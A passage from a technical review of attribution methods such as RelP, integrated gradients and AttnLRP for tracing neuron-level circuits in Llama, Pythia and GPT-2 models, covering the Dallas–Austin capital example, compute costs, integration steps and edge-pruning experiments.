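A neuron with a large share of the metric does not necessarily have a large share in the model's preference for "Austin". Adding the same amount to every logit changes the sum that the attributions divide up, but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A neuron can also receive a large attribution by promoting one of the other four tokens.

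From the 257 neurons, Arora and colleagues chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 |
| State | 6 | 0–21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The layers are consistent with the model going from the city to the state and then to the capital. But the labels are only approximate. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as a neuron for words ending in "un".

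Arora and colleagues steered each group by multiplying its activations, which changed the top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on a set of 50 such questions. For most of the questions, some multiplier between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

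These results show how a traced graph can be used to find neurons that may carry an intermediate step, which steering then tests. They do not compare RelP with IG, because Arora and colleagues drew no IG graph for this question. They also do not test individual edges, because the steering experiments measured changes in the model's output. Testing the edge from Dallas to Texas would require changing the Dallas neurons and measuring the Texas neurons, as Ameisen and colleagues do with features.

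### Automating the groups

A researcher who chooses 23 neurons by hand may find the story they expected. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. It keeps the direct RelP edge weights and gives each neuron two profiles: how much of its activation comes from each input token, and how much it contributes to each of the top logits. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles are similar, which helps to separate neurons with opposite effects on the output. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, and language models write and score descriptions of them.

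The shares in an input profile can add up correctly and still explain little. In the later layers of Llama, most of a neuron's input attribution went to the token that marks the beginning of the text. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues suspect that this happens because attention heads tend to attend to that token by default, and they exclude it from the profiles.

They ran the pipeline on all the capitals questions with 64 clusters, and tested clusters by setting their activations to zero. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

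| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Most other clusters made little difference. The "capital city first token" cluster had the same role in a question whose answer was Sacramento, where removing it made "California" the top answer at 87.1%. The "not southern capitals" cluster shows that RelP can find inhibitory neurons when they are active. The difficulty in case B arises when other neurons keep the target silent.

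The automatic graph may not show the edge from Dallas to Texas. Judging by its label, the "Dallas Texas" cluster combines neurons that the hand-made graph kept apart, which would put the step from city to state inside a single node. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler pipeline, in which a language model groups features or neurons by their descriptions. It recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step capitals questions. This suggests that the pipeline can find useful nodes, but because the groups are based on descriptions, the result is not evidence about the edge weights.

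ADAG also includes a harder test of what attribution predicts. Arora and colleagues took about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills, and correlated each neuron cluster's attribution with how often harmful advice followed. One cluster of 13 neurons had a correlation of −0.70, and another of 23 neurons had a correlation of +0.71. As these correlations would suggest, setting the first cluster to zero raised the rate of harmful advice on the original prompt from 28% to 88%, and doubling the second cluster's activations raised it to 90%.

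A cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" had a correlation of −0.57, so removing it should have made harmful advice more common. Instead, setting it to zero lowered the rate to 0%, and doubling it raised the rate to 38%. A cluster of 51 neurons with a correlation of −0.41 behaved the same way, perhaps because it helped the model follow instructions in general, as Arora and colleagues suggest. An intervention is therefore needed to determine even the direction of a cluster's effect.

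## What each method costs as the number of neurons grows

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons at every token position. An edge can connect any two neurons in different layers. Each of the 496 pairs of layers has 14,336² pairs of neurons, so a single position has about 1.02 × 10¹¹ possible edges. A ten-token prompt has 55 times as many, about 5.6 × 10¹², because an edge can start at the target neuron's position or at any earlier one.

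A gradient method can score every neuron in a few passes through the model. Scoring edges takes at least one pass for each target neuron, so researchers usually score the neurons first and then score only the edges among the highest-scoring neurons.

### One pass per target or one pass per source

The edge weights can be arranged in a grid with a row for each target neuron and a column for each source neuron. One backward pass fills in a row. Backpropagation starts at the target with a slope of 1 and works towards the input, multiplying by the local slope of each operation and adding up the routes wherever they meet. To reach the earliest layers, it has to calculate the slope at everything in between, so one pass gives the slopes for all upstream neurons. Each target needs its own pass because starting from two at once would give only the sum of their slopes.

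Ablation fills in one column of the matrix of edge weights per run, because setting a source neuron to its baseline shows the change in every later neuron. Each source needs its own run, since ablating two together would give only their joint effect.

Gradients need far less computation than ablation to score nodes, but they have almost no advantage for edges. For node scores, the grid has one row because the metric is the only target. One backward pass fills that row, while ablation needs a separate run for each of the 458,752 columns. For edges among 1,000 neurons, the grid is square, so both methods need about the same number of passes. A backward pass that skips the gradients for the learned weights also takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, since it multiplies by the same matrices in transposed form.

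### Counting the passes

The first table covers node scores for all N = 458,752 neurons at one position, with L = 32 layers and n = 10 steps. It leaves out the one or two ordinary runs that record actual and baseline values for ablation and IG.

| Node scores | Forward passes | Backward passes | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | N | 0 | 458,752 forward |
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |
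| IG, one neuron at a time | nN | nN | 4,587,520 of each |
| IG, one layer at a time | nL | nL | 320 of each |
| IG-inputs | n | n | 10 of each |
| RelP | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |

One-at-a-time methods need more passes as the number of positions in the prompt grows. The other methods need the same number of passes, though each pass takes longer.

IG-activations can't interpolate all the layers in the same run without changing what it measures. If a run overwrites the neurons in both layer 5 and layer 20, layer 20 no longer responds to layer 5, and the gradient misses part of the path. Hanna and colleagues say this is why the method of Marks and colleagues repeats its steps for each group of components that the model computes in parallel. They also describe a shortcut in the AutoCircuit library that interpolates every node at once. It takes only n passes, but its circuits were less faithful than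 those of EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

The usual compute comparison between IG and RelP is uncertain. Arora and colleagues report ten backward passes for IG and one for RelP. If they ran IG one layer at a time, with ten passes for each layer, the total for the MLPs is 320 passes, and the gap is much larger than tenfold.

The second table covers edges among K = 1,000 preselected neurons, spread evenly over the 32 layers, again with ten steps. It lists ablation twice because the number of runs depends on where one measures the effect.

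| Edge weights | Forward passes | Backward passes | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of a source, measured at the targets | K | 0 | 1,000 forward |
| Patching of one edge at a time, measured at the output | about K²/2 | 0 | about 500,000 forward |
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | K | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Single-source IG, by gradients | nK | about nK²/2 | 10,000 forward, about 5,000,000 backward |
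| Whole-layer IG | n(L − 1) | nK(L − 1)/2 | 310 forward, 155,000 backward |
| IG-inputs | n | nK | 10 forward, 10,000 backward |
| RelP | 1 | K | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |

Single-source IG takes so much compute because each interpolated run moves only one source. A backward pass on that run gives slopes for every upstream neuron, but only the moved source's slope is usable, because each of the others needs a run in which that neuron alone moves. The five million backward passes would approximate what 1,000 ablations measure exactly.

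Whole-layer IG uses the same runs for all the sources in a layer. A target in layer 20 has 20 layers before it (layers 0 to 19), each with its own ten-step path, so it needs 200 backward passes. The average over all targets is 155. IG-inputs needs ten backward passes per target because it uses one path through the input for every layer.

Measuring only direct effects doesn't change these counts much. RelP still takes one backward pass per target. Ablation still takes one run per source, because the same run can hold the outputs of all later MLPs fixed and record the new activations of their neurons. The removal weight that also holds attention and normalisation fixed takes two backward passes per target, or 2,000 in all.

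At this stage, RelP needs at least as much compute as ablation, so the choice between them should depend on whether the researcher wants shares or removal effects. RelP saves compute earlier, when it scores all 458,752 neurons in one backward pass. A researcher could select neurons with RelP and weight the edges by ablation, which would take one backward pass and about 1,000 forward passes in total.

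### Why edges between whole modules take so few passes

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. According to Hanna and colleagues, edge attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their EAP-IG method multiplies the gradient computation by the number of steps, which they set to five.

Those scores measure an edge's effect on the model's final loss. In a module graph, each module's input is the sum of all earlier modules' outputs, so the slope of the loss with respect to that input is the same for every source. One backward pass from the loss gives this slope for every module. Scoring each edge then takes only a dot product between the receiving module's slope and the change in the source's output.

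The neuron weights in the table measure the change in the target's own activation, so the calculation has to start again for each target. The graphs of Arora and colleagues also have no nodes for attention heads, so a contribution from an earlier token position has to pass through the heads within a single edge. A dot product at the target's input doesn't account for that step.

Adding attention heads as nodes would remove this obstacle. Every edge would then be a single addition to the residual stream. One RelP pass from the metric and a set of dot products would give the attribution flow of every edge. For 1,000 neurons that is about half a million dot products, which a GPU can do quickly. But the graph would be harder to read, because a connection between neurons at different positions would become a chain through one or more heads.

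Module graphs also have far fewer edges than neuron graphs. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how adding a vector to the residual stream makes a model refuse or comply with requests. From the steered layer onwards, their graphs had 8,790 edges for Gemma 2 2B, 124,441 for Llama 3.2 3B and 195,865 for Qwen 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B has about 500,000 times as many neuron pairs at a single position as the largest of these graphs has edges.

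### How many steps does IG need?

The tables are based on ten steps, but the number needed depends on the path and on how accurate the weights have to be. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't.

In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) ran this check on attributions to the input embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. They defined the error as the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output, divided by the true change. For the large version of BERT, the error was within 5% for about 60 of 100 news articles using 100 steps or fewer, and for 98 using 1,000 or fewer.

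Convergence was worse than these figures suggest, because the error didn't fall steadily as the number of steps rose. An article's error could fall within 5% and then rise again. Even with 5,000 steps, some articles had errors above 700%. Makino and colleagues found that the gradient was near zero along most of the path and changed sharply in a few narrow places, which differed from article to article. The sum misses a spike that lies between two sample points, and can give too much weight to one that a sample point lands on. Makino and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps for each input until the error settles.

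More recent models also seem to need many steps for this kind of attribution. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged reasonably well at around 500 steps, but a Qwen model was less stable, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. At 500 steps, IG-inputs would need 500,000 backward passes for the edges among 1,000 neurons.

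Finding circuits seems to require far fewer integration steps. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks with GPT-2 small, and every setting above two gave similarly faithful circuits. They suggest that the path is shorter because a clean input and its corrupted counterpart are probably much closer together than an input and an all-zero baseline. They also suggest that ranking edges may not require an accurate integral, since EAP-IG found faithful circuits even though its scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching.

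Results from a simpler method in the same paper support the second explanation. This method averages only two gradients, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input. EAP-IG outperformed it on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. Ten steps may therefore be plenty for choosing which edges to keep but too few for reading the weights as shares of a total.

The conservation check also doesn't work for IG-inputs, whose attributions need not sum to the total even with infinitely many steps. Conductance uses the same gradients and does conserve the total, so a researcher could compute both and use conductance to test whether there are enough steps. The test can still pass with too few steps, because large errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

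### A more accurate sum for the same number of passes

The ten-step sums in the gated example were inaccurate because they took the gradient at the end of each interval. If the gradient is rising, that value is higher than the average over the interval, so the sum comes out too high. For a smooth gradient and many steps, the error is approximately

(gradient at the end of the path − gradient at the start) / 2n

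with each gradient multiplied by the source's total change. In case A, this product went from −0.36 to 4.36. The formula predicts an error of 4.73/20 = 0.24 with ten steps, which is why the result was 2.24 instead of 2.00.

Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval removes most of this error. If the gradient changes at a steady rate within an interval, its value at the midpoint equals its average, so the remaining error comes from changes in that rate. Doubling the number of steps halves the endpoint error but cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter.

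The midpoint sum was exact in Case A because the case was symmetric about zero. In a more typical example, a source raises a gate from 0 to 4 with an up value of 1, and the target rises by 3.928. Ten endpoint gradients give an estimate of 4.03, an error of 2.6%, and ten midpoint gradients give 3.932, an error of 0.1%.

Cheng and colleagues use midpoints in their ten-step version of EAP-IG and note that this requires no extra computation. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, optimise where to place the sample points, which they say can reduce computation by up to a factor of four. Even a fourfold reduction from ten steps would leave IG-inputs with more than twice as many backward passes as RelP.

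Midpoints are less useful for paths like those Makino and colleagues found, because either rule can miss a spike much narrower than the gap between sample points. They did not test midpoint sums, but in their tests Gauss–Legendre integration, which is very accurate on smooth functions, did consistently worse than the plain sum.

### Running time and memory

The number of passes doesn't reliably predict running time, because a GPU can do many calculations in parallel. In a backward pass from one neuron on a short prompt, the GPU may spend most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and do little arithmetic on each. Processing 50 targets together would let it fetch the weights only once.

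Arora and colleagues' first implementation made its gradient calls one after another, and they list the resulting low hardware use as a limitation. For *ADAG*, they rewrote it to batch the gradient computations, reuse the saved forward pass, and avoid unnecessary waiting between the CPU and GPU. They also split datasets across GPUs and spread larger models over several of them, which let them trace Qwen3 32B. With four H100 GPUs, they traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours, or about 8.6 seconds of GPU time per problem.

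This timing is for RelP alone, so it doesn't show how much longer IG would take. Arora and colleagues compare the two methods by the number of backward passes. Ten times as many passes could take less than ten times as long if the ten points on the path run together on a GPU that would otherwise be partly idle.

Running the ten steps of IG-inputs in parallel takes more memory, because each backward pass needs the activations from its own forward pass, and all ten sets have to be kept at once. RelP saves one set and uses it for every target. Neither method has to load sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which Arora and colleagues mention as an advantage of neurons for large models.

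A graph of all the neurons would be hard to store. At two bytes per weight, the edges at one position would take about 204 gigabytes, and those for a ten-token prompt about 11 terabytes. The weights among 1,000 neurons fit in one megabyte.

### What preselection can miss

For their edge experiments, Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest node scores, which left at most about 500,000 possible edges per example. Any edge method applied after this step misses the edges to and from the excluded neurons, however accurate its weights are.

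A neuron can have strong edges and still get a low node score. If it sends a flow of +2 logits through one target and −2 through another, its total attribution is zero, and preselection drops it along with both edges. RelP also gives a score near zero to a suppressed neuron that is inactive on the input. If the method holds attention patterns constant, a neuron that matters only by changing an attention head's pattern also scores near zero.

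Some of these omissions are easy to detect. Preselection saves passes only by reducing the number of targets, and the backward pass from each kept target still calculates the slopes of all upstream neurons, including the dropped ones. Storing the weights from all these neurons to 1,000 targets would take less than a gigabyte per position. A researcher could then look for dropped neurons with a large flow into any kept target and add them to the graph. In the example, this would recover the neuron with flows of +2 and −2 if either of its targets was kept. For direct RelP weights, a researcher can also add up the contributions of the kept sources and the token embeddings and compare the total with the target's activation. A large shortfall means that much of the target's value came from neurons outside the graph.

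This check won't find a silent neuron, because its activation is close to zero and so its weight as a source is too. Ablation can find it if the neuron suppressing it is among the 1,000 selected. Removing that suppressor changes the activations of all later neurons, selected or not, so the silent neuron would become active in that run. But if a second suppressor acts as a backup, removing only one of them may change very little.

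## Whether the two methods pick the same neurons

A graph can include an edge only if preselection keeps both of its neurons. If integrated gradients (IG) and RelP select different neurons, their graphs will differ regardless of how each method weights the edges. Researchers can compare the two selections by counting the neurons they share, or by ablating everything outside each selection and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. These comparisons can disagree, because two sets with few neurons in common may reproduce the behaviour equally well.

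### RelP and activation patching

RelP's most striking result comes from a comparison with attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, rather than with IG. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They built 100 pairs of these sentences, swapping the two names' roles within each pair, and used the difference between the names' logits as the metric. They measured the true effects by activation patching and calculated how closely each method's estimates correlated with them.

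For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other models tested, which were smaller GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. The gaps were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

These correlations compare scores for whole MLP outputs, not single neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the coordinates of an MLP's output, so errors in individual coordinates could cancel. A Pearson correlation also depends heavily on extreme values, so one block with a huge, wrong estimate can bring it close to zero even if the estimates for the other blocks are good.

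RelP and IG were also used to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as IG's and took less compute to find. RelP's large advantage over the ordinary gradient therefore did not extend to IG, at least in this small model.

### Two hundred neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on MLP neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the four agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, each with its own sentence template:

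| Task | Original input and verb | Counterfactual input and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

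For each task, they scored every neuron on 300 training pairs and averaged the scores. They used the counterfactual input as the baseline for both methods, and for IG they used IG-activations with ten steps. They kept the k neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their dataset means, and measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for many values of k to get a curve for each method, then averaged each method's curves over the four tasks.

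With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, while IG needed more. RelP also improved the circuits built from coordinates of the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and slightly improved those built from autoencoder features of the MLP outputs. It did not beat IG on autoencoder features of the residual stream. This matters little for a graph of neurons, but it is evidence against RelP being better for every kind of node.

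Pairs like these are easy to generate from a template but hard to find for ordinary text. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a zero baseline, which needs no counterfactual input, and kept the test unchanged. They report that the same findings held, and also cite supporting results from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

### Forty-four of the top fifty

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* counts the neurons that both methods pick in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model. It uses 400 pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The metric is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, which equals the difference in their logits. The RelP scores use a zero baseline, while the IG scores come from IG-activations with a counterfactual baseline and eight steps.

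The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Since the model has 131,072 MLP neurons at each token position, two unrelated rankings would hardly ever share even one.

The researchers also built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean-ablating this circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving it the values from the counterfactual input moved that preference 83% of the way to its value on that input. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings. RelP had supplied most of the candidates for the circuit, so the neurons' high RelP ranks partly result from that selection. Their high IG ranks are better evidence that the two methods agree.

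The study also varied RelP. One variation replaced the zero baseline with the counterfactual one. Another let the gradient pass through later MLPs, which changes the measured effect on the output from direct to total.

| What changed | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP replaced by IG | 44 | – |
| Zero baseline replaced by counterfactual baseline | 50 | 944 |
| Direct effects replaced by total effects | 42 | 356 |

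Switching between direct and total effects changed the top 50 neurons slightly more than switching between RelP and IG did. Further down the ranking, it replaced about two thirds of the neurons. Yet the two sets of 1,024 neurons had almost the same effect when ablated with the relevant attention heads. The set chosen by direct effects removed 97.6% of the preference, and the set chosen by total effects removed 94.9%. A small overlap between two rankings is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

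The choice of neurons still matters for a graph, because two circuits that reproduce the same behaviour will have different edges if they contain different neurons. Arora and colleagues preselected 1,000 neurons for their edge experiments, a number that extends well into the part of the ranking where the two lists for Pythia-1B diverged.

In the study, scoring all the MLP neurons at one token position on one A40 GPU took about 40 seconds with RelP and about two minutes with IG. IG took only about three times as long, even though it used eight steps and RelP used one pass.

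### From whole modules to single neurons

The size of the unit can change which method looks better. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested IG (IG-inputs with ten steps) and AttnLRP, which, unlike RelP, also propagates relevance through the attention pattern. They ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and then with single MLP neurons at single token positions.

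They built circuits from the highest-ranked units and set every other unit to its counterfactual value. They scored the rankings with two metrics, CPR and compactness. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, measured on a linear scale. About 80% of that area comes from circuits with at least a fifth of all the units, so CPR mostly measures how faithful large circuits are. Compactness measures how often a circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one. It averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the units as much weight as those with 10% to 100%.

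The next table averages the published scores over the eight tasks tested on both sizes of unit. Four are the agreement tasks, and the other four are addition and arithmetic problems about months, weekdays and hours.

| Method | CPR, modules | CPR, neurons | Compactness, modules | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.14 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Expected gradients | 1.11 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
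| AttnLRP | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.66 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.45 | 6.22 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Random order | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On whole modules, IG did better than AttnLRP by both scores on all eight tasks. On neurons, IG still had the higher compactness on every task, but AttnLRP had the higher CPR. AttnLRP therefore did better only for large circuits of neurons. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found the same split when they ranked neurons and attention heads together. Researchers want small circuits that they can read, so compactness is probably the more relevant score for choosing the nodes of a graph.

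AttnLRP also had the advantage of more data. To equalise compute, Arora, Acharya and colleagues allowed it up to 5,000 examples with one backward pass each, while IG used at most 500 examples with ten passes each.

Expected gradients is another way to avoid the extra passes. It takes one gradient per example, at a random point on the path, and averages over the dataset. Its results were almost identical to those of ten-step IG, so IG need not take more backward passes than RelP to rank neurons over many examples. On a single prompt, one random point would give a very noisy estimate, so this method does not help with tracing one answer.

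Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested RelP on whole modules rather than single neurons, using 12 model-task combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. RelP's average CPR on the validation data was 0.72, compared with 1.30 for ten-step IG and 1.32 for AttnLRP. This conflicts with an earlier paper by Arora and colleagues, which reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the same benchmark.

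RelP's treatment of attention probably explains part of the low score. On the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, RelP with constant attention patterns scored 0.25, about the same as a random ordering. Letting the ordinary gradient pass through the patterns raised the score to 1.41. But the same change left the score on this task at 0.25 in Qwen2.5 and lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama. AttnLRP scored at least 1.35 on the task in all four models.

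The number of integration steps also mattered more than the earlier work on GPT-2 suggested. Across the 12 combinations, IG averaged 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. On the names task, going from five steps to ten raised GPT-2 Small from 1.29 to 1.54 and Qwen2.5 from 0.25 to 1.37. Testing five steps on GPT-2 Small alone would not have revealed the failure in Qwen2.5.

Conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change at that step, gave almost the same average as IG-inputs with the same number of steps (0.83 versus 0.82). The misspecified integral in IG-inputs therefore seems to do little harm when the goal is only to rank whole modules.

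Activation patching averaged about 1.15, which made it a worse guide to building a circuit than ten-step IG or AttnLRP, even though it measures each module's effect exactly. Patching one module at a time misses modules that have backups, while a circuit test ablates hundreds at once. A high correlation with activation patching, like RelP's in GPT-2 Large, therefore does not guarantee a good circuit.

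### Learning which neurons to keep

Researchers can also train the scores rather than calculate them from a formula. Matryoshka attribution starts with a score of zero for every neuron. Each training step draws a random circuit size k and converts the scores into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A neuron with a mask value of 0.3 is set to 30% of its usual value plus 70% of its counterfactual value. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

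The method is closely related to IG. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is proportional to a version of IG-inputs, apart from a small error and a constant that doesn't change the ranking. This version weights each point t on the path by 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. When they turned off learning, the scores on neurons were close to IG's, with an average CPR of 1.51 and a compactness of 0.60.

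Training then raised CPR to 6.22. During training, the neurons with low scores move towards their counterfactual values, so the gradients come to measure what each neuron contributes when many of the others are already ablated. This is closer to what a circuit test measures.

Faithfulness rises far above 1 when the ranking leaves out neurons that oppose the right answer, so a CPR of 6.22 does not mean that the circuits reproduce the model six times as well. A graph meant to explain how the model reached its output should include those neurons.

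Training made less difference for small circuits. On neurons, Matryoshka attribution had a compactness of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for IG. Drawing small values of k more often raised its compactness to about 0.62 but lowered CPR to 3.90. Two older methods, differentiable binary masking and node pruning, learn a mask for one preferred circuit size. They reached CPRs of 4.76 and 2.85 on neurons, but their compactness scores were only 0.25 and 0.19, well below even the ordinary gradient's. Learned masks were much better than IG or AttnLRP for identifying neurons that a large circuit could do without, but hardly better for finding the few that matter most.

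### Why the results differ

The three comparisons on single neurons differ in several ways at once:

| | Arora and colleagues | *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | *Matryoshka attribution* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| MLPs | Gated | Not gated | Gated |
| IG interpolates | Activations, 10 steps | Activations, 8 steps | Inputs, 10 steps |
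| Relevance method | RelP | RelP, direct effects | AttnLRP |
| Comparison | Circuits under mean ablation | Shared neurons | Circuits under counterfactual ablation |

The baseline probably doesn't explain why there is a gap between the methods in Llama while they agree in Pythia-1B. Changing it left RelP's top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B unchanged, and Arora and colleagues report the same findings with both baselines. The task is not a good explanation either, since both studies used subject–verb agreement, but it can affect the size of a gap. In *Matryoshka attribution*, IG's lead over AttnLRP in compactness on neurons was about 0.03 on the agreement tasks and 0.08 on the arithmetic tasks.

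The architecture is a more plausible cause. When the counterfactual is close to the actual input, the half rule makes RelP give less weight than IG to long routes through Llama's gated MLPs. Pythia has no gates, so it avoids this difference. The Pythia-1B study also blocked RelP's routes through other MLPs, which left fewer nonlinear steps between a neuron and the output. Both factors leave fewer sources of disagreement between the methods on Pythia. Greater depth may also increase disagreement, because the gradient has more chances to change sharply along IG's path when the route is longer. Running both methods on a gated and an ungated model of the same depth would help separate these causes.

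The results may also be compatible as they stand. The Pythia-1B study compared IG with RelP only on the top 50 neurons, while the Llama circuits needed about 200. The two methods could agree on the top 50 neurons but differ on the next 150, and that difference could explain the gap in faithfulness.

The conflict between the two Llama studies is harder to resolve. On the same four agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues found that RelP's small circuits were better than IG's, while Arora, Acharya and colleagues found in *Matryoshka attribution* that IG's circuits were more compact than AttnLRP's. The studies differ in the version of IG, the treatment of attention, the form of ablation and what counts as "small". The smallest circuits in *Matryoshka attribution* contain 0.1% of the units, or about 459 neurons per token position, which is more than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed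 in total.

These circuits and shared-neuron counts come from scores averaged over many examples, but a traced graph, like the one for the Dallas question, usually explains a single prompt. Errors that cancel out over 300 sentence pairs remain in a single prompt, so the two methods could agree less there than they did in Pythia-1B. A researcher could guard against this by scoring the neurons with both methods and keeping any that either one ranks highly. With IG-inputs, this takes about 11 backward passes for the whole model, far fewer than the edge calculations that follow.

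## Which method finds the better edges

The main evidence on edges between individual neurons is one pruning experiment, in which RelP beat integrated gradients (IG). But the two methods were probably measuring different kinds of effect, and the experiment tested the choice of neurons to keep based on the edges, not the edges themselves. On a benchmark that does cut individual edges, but between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP does about as well as the ordinary gradient.

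### Pruning a graph of a thousand neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the pruning experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same subject–verb agreement tasks they had used to compare rankings of neurons. They started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest node scores, which can form up to 500,000 edges on one example. For each edge they calculated the attribution flow, which rescales the edge weight to measure how much of the output passes along that edge. They then kept the k edges with the largest absolute flow.

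A neuron left the circuit if it lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. Arora and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to their dataset means and measured faithfulness and completeness as before. They repeated this for different values of k and for three kinds of edge weight:

| Method | Steps | Routes through other MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 10 | Probably included |
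| RelP with stop-gradients | 1 | Blocked |
| RelP without stop-gradients | 1 | Included |

RelP with stop-gradients did best. It reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, and Arora and colleagues report that it Pareto-dominated the other two, so neither offered a better trade-off between circuit size and score. They also describe its completeness as "high", presumably meaning good, since they define completeness so that lower values are better.

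In a later paper, *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use the same tracing algorithm, which they say their earlier paper found to be optimal.

The number of edges is uncertain by a factor of two. Arora and colleagues describe 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but that is 20% of the 500,000 candidates. They may have calculated the percentage from all 1,000,000 pairs of 1,000 sources and 1,000 targets, although half of those pairs can't have an edge because a source has to come before its target.

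The pruning rule is also incomplete. The earliest neurons in the graph receive no edges from other neurons, so the rule, applied strictly, would remove them, then any neurons that depended only on them, and so on until nothing was left. Arora and colleagues must have counted edges from the token embeddings and to the output, or made an exception for neurons at the two ends, but they don't say which.

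### Relevance propagation or direct effects?

The best-performing version of RelP uses stop-gradients so that it measures only direct effects. Arora and colleagues mention stop-gradients only when they describe RelP, so their IG weights probably included indirect effects too. That makes RelP without stop-gradients the closer match for IG, but they don't say in the text whether it performed better than IG.

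The two versions of RelP differ only in the stop-gradients, so the experiment shows that the kind of effect matters. One reason may be that ranking edges by total effects keeps too many edges between the same few neurons. Suppose that ten neurons form a chain, each copying the one before, and the last one drives the output. With direct effects, the nine edges between neighbors have a flow of 1 and all the others have a flow of zero, so keeping nine edges preserves the whole chain. With total effects, every neuron affects every later one, so all 45 pairs have a flow of 1. The nine edges kept could then all connect the same five neurons. The other five would lose all their edges, and ablating them would break the chain.

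IG may have had the same disadvantage. If so, blocking the indirect routes might have improved IG as much as it improved RelP.

The comparison also depends on which version of IG the paper used. Its label and formula point to two different versions, but IG-inputs is more plausible because the single-source formula would take millions of backward passes per example. The paper gives its edge formulas for the setting without counterfactual inputs. If the experiments used IG-inputs in that setting, the path probably started from all-zero embeddings, and ten steps can be far too few for such a path.

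Two further choices could have favoured RelP. Arora and colleagues define each method's flow with that method's own node scores, so IG could have done worse because of its node scores even if its edge weights were equally good. They also don't say which method selected the 1,000 neurons. If it was RelP, IG's edge weights were tested on neurons that RelP had selected.

### A test of edges that removes neurons

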